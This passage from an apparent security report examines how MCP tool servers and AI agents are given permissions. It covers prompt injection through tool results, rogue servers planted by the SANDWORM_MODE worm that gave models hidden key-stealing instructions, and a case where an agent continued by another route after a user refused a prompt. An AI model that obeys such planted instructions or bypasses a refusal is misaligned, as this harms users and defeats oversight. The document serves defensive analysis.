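$$\min \sum_j c_j x_j \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{j \in S_i} x_j \ge 1 \text{ for every call } i$$

*Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) points out that Zhu and colleagues don't discuss whether the lowest-cost set is unique. Suppose the invoice server needs Okafor's email address, which is in both the contact list and the mail archive. Permission to read either would do. Neither permission includes the other, so neither is smaller in the way that "read one folder" is smaller than "read all folders". The solver will pick whichever has the lower cost, but somebody had to decide that reading contacts has a lower cost than reading mail. In such cases there is no single minimum to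 know, in advance or later. Yang and colleagues' reviewers discarded scenarios where the difference in privilege was unclear, so the results don't show how models handle them.

There seem to be no figures for MiniScope's effect on attack success or task completion comparable to Progent's. Planted text can't directly make the solver choose a wider set of permissions. But if a hijacked model supplies the list of calls, the solver will find the minimum permissions needed to carry out the attack, and the user's approval is then the only remaining safeguard.

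### Can planted text widen a task's permissions?

One objection to Progent is that an attacker who can steer the agent may also steer the model that writes the agent's permissions. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) raises this objection, warning that malicious instructions in a tool's result may lead the update step to loosen the policy.

Shi and colleagues tried three attacks on the policy model, including planted text instructing it to allow every tool. Attack success increased only marginally, even though the software approved every expansion automatically to simulate a careless user. The solver's check therefore gave no protection, and the policy model mostly resisted the planted text by itself. This is good evidence about that model and those attacks, but it isn't a guarantee, which applies only when somebody refuses bad expansions.

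Defenders of per-task permissions have a better reply, which is that a separate component can set them before it receives any untrusted text. Shi and colleagues tested a version of Progent that never updated its first policy. The policy model had received only the user's request and the tool definitions, and attack success on AgentDojo was 2.5%. The full system reduced attack success by 38.9 percentage points, and this first policy alone achieved 37.4 of them. CapScope, a system for coding agents described in *Authority Is Not a String* (2026), follows the same principle. The host sets a ceiling on permissions for the whole task before repository text or tool output is available, and any sub-agents get permissions within that ceiling.

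This protection is incomplete if the component reads tool definitions, which may be poisoned. Shi and colleagues' attacks came through data that tools returned, so the 2.5% figure doesn't cover poisoned definitions. A host could reduce the risk by giving the component only definitions that somebody has reviewed and pinned.

Some tasks can't be specified without untrusted text. In one of Shi and colleagues' examples, a user asks the agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice. At first the agent only needs to find that email. But the list includes a request for a summary of recent emails on Slack, which requires three more tools. A component can learn this only by reading the email, which exposes it to untrusted text. The agent must stop or ask the user.

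For the invoice server, the bookkeeper's own request usually contains enough information to set the permissions. A fixed list is still useful as an outer limit. Progent supports fixed rules that no single-task policy can override, so a publisher or employer could review and sign the maximum permissions while a shielded component chooses a smaller set for each task.

### How carefully people read permission prompts

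The success rate of attacks against Progent fell to zero when a person reviewed the first policy and every expansion of it. The researchers assumed a security-conscious user who would, for example, refuse to let the agent send money to just anyone. Only 6% of policy updates on AgentDojo needed approval. Another system, in *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026), needed an average of 0.75 approval prompts per harmless task. At that rate, someone who gives an agent 40 such tasks a day would get about 30 prompts.

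There is a good deal of evidence that people don't read prompts carefully:

- Parkinson and colleagues' elastic proposal cites a company's report that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission prompts. Most of those requests were presumably legitimate, so the figure alone doesn't prove carelessness.
- In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only 3 of 16 participants said they read prompts carefully, and 13 said they used "Always Allow" simply to dismiss them. The sample is tiny, but few people would exaggerate their own carelessness.
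- *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents mishandling files. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 the user had switched to automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt didn't explain what the command would do.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) studied 113 participants from outside the software industry as they supervised a simulated assistant through a day with 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond the user's requests, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass. Participants who had to approve or reject every action still approved 40% of these overreaching actions.

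Another group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, then approved 67% of the unrequested actions they were asked about. Overall, this group blocked about 40% of unrequested actions, compared with 60% for the group that reviewed each action individually.

Fatigue is a poor explanation for that difference, because the group with rules saw fewer prompts (10.9 on average, against 18). Perhaps setting rules made people feel they had already dealt with the risk, though the study didn't test this. Some approvals may also have been sensible. Nearly everybody let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, an unrequested step that many people would welcome. The money and messages weren't real, and Yan added participants to the group with rules after the random assignment had ended. The study is therefore better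 evidence that people approve unrequested actions than that rules make them do so.

Commercial agents often offer only one alternative to frequent prompts: having a language model review calls, with little or no user control over that model, according to *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026). Refusing a prompt doesn't always stop the agent. An interviewee in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) refused several requests, but the agent continued by another route.

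Better wording may help more than extra prompts. Someone who approves `python3 setup.py` approves whatever code that file contains, and the prompt doesn't describe what that code does. Participants in *Options, Not Clicks* granted limited permissions 3.5 times as often when the prompt offered suitable limits. For the year-end mailing, the bookkeeper could get one prompt for "send 400 invoices, one to each customer" instead of 400 prompts for `send_invoice`. On an ordinary day, invoicing Okafor would need no prompt, so a request to mail all 400 customers would be much easier to notice.

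## Who should do the checking?

The bookkeeper is a poor choice for checking a tool server because people often approve permission prompts without reading them. The maker of the operating system, the developers of hosts and servers, the registries that list servers, and the firm that uses the servers could each do part of the checking.

### The operating system

An operating system can apply a check to every program on the computer, including servers whose publishers would rather avoid it. The operating system's maker can also turn the check on by default, which protects people who have never heard of MCP.

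Microsoft has gone furthest in this direction. Its *Securing the Model Context Protocol* (May 2025) set five requirements for a server to appear in a new Windows 11 registry, a list on each computer through which hosts find tool servers. (It is separate from the older Windows Registry, which stores settings.) Microsoft warned that the requirements might change, and some seem to have changed. It released a public preview in November 2025 and still labels the registry as prerelease in its documentation.

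| Requirement announced in May 2025 | What the preview does by default |
|---|---|
| Signed code | Enforces it for local servers, which need a trusted signature |
| Package identity | Enforces it for local servers |
| Declared privileges | Requires servers to declare access to the user's folders, but gives all of them internet access |
| Tool definitions fixed at runtime | Requires a fixed tool list in the server's manifest, but may not block a different list later |
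| Security testing | Doesn't appear to require it |

According to Microsoft's *Ignite 2025* (2025), the registry returns only servers that have an identity from trusted signing, declare their capabilities and run in a contained environment. These criteria omit security testing, which takes the most work of the five requirements. Software can check a signature or a manifest automatically, but a person has to design and assess a security test.

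The rule on tool definitions could help prevent rug pulls. If hosts took the tool list from the signed package, a publisher would have to release a new package to change it, and the WhatsApp attack described earlier would fail. If hosts took the list from the running server, Windows would have to compare it with the signed list to catch a change. In its documentation, Microsoft requires the list in the manifest but doesn't say whether Windows makes this comparison.

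A contained server runs under a separate agent account, which is a big improvement on the usual arrangement, where it inherits all the user's permissions. But the container is much wider than the invoice server needs:

| Permission | What the invoice server needs | What Windows allows a contained server |
|---|---|---|
| Files | One invoice folder | No user files at first, then standard folders such as Documents if the user agrees |
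| Network | One mail service | The whole internet |
| Programs | None | Any program in the agent's own session |
| The user's saved credentials | None | None directly |

The file permission also belongs to the host, not the server. If the bookkeeper lets the invoice server read Documents, every other server on that host can read Documents too. A malicious server can therefore read the other servers' folders with its own code and, since internet access is unrestricted, send the files anywhere. The attacker doesn't need to steer the model into combining the servers' permissions.

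Several kinds of server are not contained. An administrator or developer can register a remote server by its web address, which leaves Windows no package to inspect. Microsoft's *Preparing for what's next* (2025) describes a second, more permissive policy for developers who want to test servers that don't meet the requirements. The containment also applies only to servers that a host reaches through the Windows registry, so a host that starts a server from its own configuration file, as many do, bypasses it.

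The stricter default puts the burden on publishers. A contained server must be a Windows executable in a signed package, while many existing servers are Python or JavaScript programs that a launcher downloads. MCPB bundles, the one-click format for desktop hosts, don't qualify either, and Microsoft warns that servers in them aren't accessible through the registry unless the user reduces its protections.

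Packaged servers are easier to register, because Windows registers them automatically when the user installs the app they belong to, according to Microsoft's *Register an MCP server from an app with package identity*. Someone who installs an accounting program may therefore get a tool server without asking for one, although Microsoft said in November 2025 that the agent features were off until the user turned them on.

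### Microsoft Execution Containers

Microsoft has since released a second system, Microsoft Execution Containers (MXC), which doesn't depend on the registry. The developer of an agent or host lists the files and network destinations it may use, and the operating system enforces the list. Microsoft's *Windows platform security for AI agents* (2026) introduced an early preview in June. Exame's *Microsoft traz novas ferramentas de IA para o Windows* (2026) dates the general release to 7 October.

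MXC can restrict network destinations, which the registry's containment doesn't do. But it protects only programs whose developers adopt it. Clubic's *Microsoft veut empêcher les agents IA de faire n'importe quoi* reports that GitHub Copilot and OpenAI's Codex already support it, and that Anthropic's Claude Code is due to follow. Even in those programs, it covers only the tasks the developer chose to isolate.

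MXC also has a practical answer to the question of how to find a program's minimum permissions. It offers three modes:

- **Enforcement** blocks any operation that the list doesn't allow.
- **Learning** blocks the same operations and records each one, so that the developer can see what was missing.
- **Permissive** lets these operations through and records them.

A developer could run the invoice server in permissive mode for a week and turn the record of its operations into a list of permissions. The list would omit anything the server does only at the end of the year. If the server was already malicious that week, the record would also include its harmful operations, so somebody still has to read the record before approving the list.

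### The developer and the user

The case for leaving the decision to developers and users is that they know what a server is for. Only a firm's bookkeeper, for example, can say whether the firm wants a program to send its invoices. Programmers also run new commands all day, so a protocol that refused to run unfamiliar ones would be useless to them.

Anthropic took roughly this position in 2026 in a dispute with OX Security. ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector* describes OX's test of GPT Researcher, an AI research program that lets users add their own local MCP servers by entering the command that starts each one. The researchers entered an ordinary operating system command instead. No MCP server started and they got an error message, but the computer running GPT Researcher had already carried out the command.

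OX first suspected LangChain, whose software connects GPT Researcher to MCP, and then traced the behaviour to Anthropic's original MCP code. Both companies said the behaviour was expected. Anthropic told OX that it wasn't a valid vulnerability because it "requires explicit user permission for the file change". Anthropic later updated its security policy to advise caution with such local connections, and said developers are responsible for securing their code.

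OX replied that "developers are not security engineers", and that nobody can expect tens of thousands of them each to find and fix a flaw that comes with the official development kits. Its researchers say they ran commands on six live services run by companies with paying customers and obtained ten vulnerability listings rated high or critical. These results support OX's claim that developers make this mistake. The report's figure of 200,000 servers at risk is weaker evidence, because a server is exposed in this way only if someone untrusted can choose the command.

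Anthropic's answer is convincing for a program on the user's own computer. The bookkeeper who adds a local server has decided to run a program, and could have run the same program without MCP. The answer fails for a website, where the person who enters the command may be a stranger and the computer belongs to the company that runs the site. The stranger has no right to give permission on the company's behalf. This is the confused deputy problem again, with the web service as the deputy.

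As a safer default, the development kit could accept start commands only from a file that the operator controls, unless a developer explicitly switches on accepting them from web requests. A website's developer could then no longer allow this by accident. A list of permitted commands would help less if it included launchers such as uvx, since these can download and run almost any package. Jake Moore of the security company ESET suspects that Anthropic's refusal to patch the behaviour means a fix would break existing functions. An explicit switch would also break some, but only for developers who hadn't yet turned it on.

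### The official MCP Registry

A registry can check a publisher once for everyone who installs the server. The MCP project launched its official registry as a preview in September 2025. It stores a description of each server and its package location or web address, while the code stays on npm, PyPI or wherever else the publisher put it.

The registry mainly verifies names:

1. A server's name begins with a web domain in reverse order or with a GitHub account. A name that begins with `com.postmarkapp` belongs to whoever controls postmarkapp.com.
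2. The publisher proves control of the domain, for example by adding a record to its public settings, or logs in to the GitHub account.
3. For a package on a site such as npm, the registry also checks that the package itself contains the server's registry name. Somebody who can't change the package therefore can't claim it.

This solves much of the `postmark-mcp` problem. The impostor couldn't have registered a server under Postmark's domain, but he could have registered one called `postmark-mcp` under his own GitHub account, and it would have passed every check. To catch it, the user would have had to notice the account name, or the host would have needed a rule that accepts Postmark servers only from Postmark.

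The name check also doesn't protect against a hijacked account. The attacker in the `dforge-mcp` case had access to the maintainer's account and could presumably have used it to log in to the registry. Similarly, someone who bought an expired domain could prove control of it.

The registry leaves malware scanning to the sites that store the packages, and ratings or reviews to catalogues built on top of it. Its moderators can remove a harmful entry after somebody reports it. This arrangement keeps publishing easy and open, and it works as long as users don't mistake a listing for an endorsement.

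### Curated catalogues

The staff of a curated catalogue go further by deciding which servers to list. They can test a server before accepting it, refuse one that asks for too many permissions, and withdraw it later. This is the closest thing to the security testing that Microsoft's criteria now omit. Their work also benefits every user, whereas a firm's own inspection normally helps only that firm.

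OX Security's November figures favour catalogues in one respect, because if most malicious servers are malicious when they first appear, a single review before listing might catch them. But `postmark-mcp` was clean for its first 15 versions, so a catalogue that reviewed only new servers would have accepted it.

Reviewing every release is expensive. Suppose a catalogue lists 1,000 servers, each publishes one release a month, and a careful review takes four hours:

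$$1{,}000 \times 12 \times 4 = 48{,}000 \text{ hours a year}$$

At 1,600 working hours a year, that takes 30 full-time reviewers. Reviewing only the first version of each server would take 4,000 hours, or two and a half reviewers. Automated scans cost far less, but they missed many of the harmful releases that Aun and colleagues wrote.

Much of the burden of curation falls on small publishers. A company can assign somebody to answer a reviewer's questions and prepare the required package, but a volunteer with one useful server may give up. Security fixes also have to wait for review unless the catalogue has a faster route for them. If it does, an attacker would try to pass off a harmful release as an urgent fix.

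Even well-funded reviewers miss malware. Apple reviews every app before it enters the App Store, yet in 2015 the store distributed apps infected with XcodeGhost. The apps' developers had unknowingly used a tampered copy of Xcode, Apple's programming software, which added the harmful code as it built the apps. Much like the TanStack packages, the apps came from their real publishers and had valid signatures.

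Apple could at least remove the infected apps from its store. A catalogue for tool servers can do the same, although installed copies would keep working, as they did with `postmark-mcp`.

### The firm that uses the server

An employer knows which data its staff handle and can impose rules that individual users can't switch off. A public catalogue can't know that the salary sheet must stay away from the scanning service, but the firm can. The NSA's guide of May 2026 is written for such organisations, especially those with sensitive systems. Its main recommendations on containment and oversight are:

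- **Sandboxing:** run each tool with strict limits, and explicitly deny the server any files and internal networks it doesn't need.
- **Outgoing traffic:** send external connections through a filtering proxy that permits only specific web addresses and methods of access.
- **Separation:** group tools by the sensitivity of the data they handle, and prefer local servers for private data.
- **Inventory:** list every deployed server with its version, patch history and known security problems.
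- **Scanning:** search the network regularly for servers that are unauthorized, outdated or open to anybody without a login.
- **Logging:** record each call with its exact parameters and the identities involved.

It also advises firms to choose servers that are still maintained and to audit the code of new ones under their strictest procedure. For agentic AI in general, it refers readers to *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services*, guidance that Australia's cyber security centre and partner governments issued in April 2026.

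When somebody reports a flaw in a server, the inventory shows which computers run that server, and the sandbox limits the damage until the firm updates them.

A network scan, though, finds only programs that accept network connections, so it would normally miss a local server such as the bookkeeper's. To find it, the firm needs software on the computer itself that reads the hosts' configuration files or watches which programs start.

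Commercial products are beginning to do part of this checking. *Microsoft Ignite 2026* (Burgerhout, 2026) describes a preview of Intune, Microsoft's system for managing company computers, that detects AI agents on them. If it finds an agent the company hasn't approved, it marks the computer as noncompliant, and another Microsoft service then blocks that computer's access to company data. However, this checks only agents, so an approved agent can still start an unapproved tool server.

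Employers can't always do the checking, because many firms have no security staff. A firm with one bookkeeper won't run a filtering proxy or scan its network every week, so it needs a host and an operating system with safe defaults.

### Who could have stopped SANDWORM_MODE?

In February 2026, the security company Socket reported a worm (malware that spreads by itself) in at least 19 npm packages. According to Infosecurity Magazine, most of the packages had names that imitated well-known ones, such as `suport-color` for `supports-color`. The imitation did the same job as the original, so a programmer who installed it might not notice anything wrong.

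The worm, which Socket tracks as SANDWORM_MODE, stole passwords and keys from the computer. It also added a rogue MCP server to the configuration files of Claude Desktop, Cursor, Windsurf and Continue, an assistant for the code editor VS Code. That server gave the model hidden instructions to collect more keys and access tokens.

The rogue server needed only a host that starts whatever its configuration file lists. It did not have to be approved under a familiar name or appear in a catalogue.

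| Who | Could they have refused to start the rogue server? |
|---|---|
| Microsoft, through the Windows registry | No, because the hosts' own configuration files bypass it |
| The official MCP Registry or a catalogue | No, unless the host accepted only listed servers |
| The user | Only if the host asked first |
| The host's developer | Yes, by making the host check new entries before starting them |
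| The employer | Yes, if the host obeys a list that only an administrator can change |

npm had an earlier opportunity, since it could have rejected the packages that carried the worm. It removed them after Socket reported them. npm's later block on install scripts might not have helped, because the imitation of `supports-color` ran its harmful code when another program loaded it.

The case also weakens Anthropic's argument about user permission. The user can approve or reject a change that an assistant proposes to its configuration file, but malware can write to the same file without asking. A host that treats every entry in the file as approved can't distinguish the malware's changes from those the user accepted.

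A host could keep a separate record of approvals:

1. When the user adds a server, the host shows the full command and stores its hash after the user agrees.
2. At every start, the host computes the hash of each entry in the configuration file and compares it with the stored ones.
3. If an entry is new or has changed, the host doesn't start that server until the user has approved it.

A prompt like this would be easier to notice than most, because it would appear when the user hadn't added anything. But the record must be stored where the user's other programs can't write to it. The worm ran with the user's own permissions, so it could otherwise have added its own hash. The host's developer can't solve this problem alone, because the host needs either storage that the operating system protects from those programs or a list that an administrator controls.

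Refusing the rogue server would have stopped only part of the theft, because the worm also began stealing keys directly as soon as it ran. Sandboxing the installation could have prevented both kinds of theft. If a coding assistant had installed the package in a container with access only to the project folder, the worm couldn't have read keys elsewhere on the disk or edited the hosts' configuration files. A programmer who typed the install command in an ordinary terminal wouldn't have had this protection.

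An egress allowlist would have helped block some of the routes the worm used to send data out. The worm tried a Cloudflare address, then private GitHub repositories, and finally hid data in DNS requests. A strict allowlist would block the Cloudflare address, but programmers usually need GitHub, and blocking the last route also requires control over DNS lookups.
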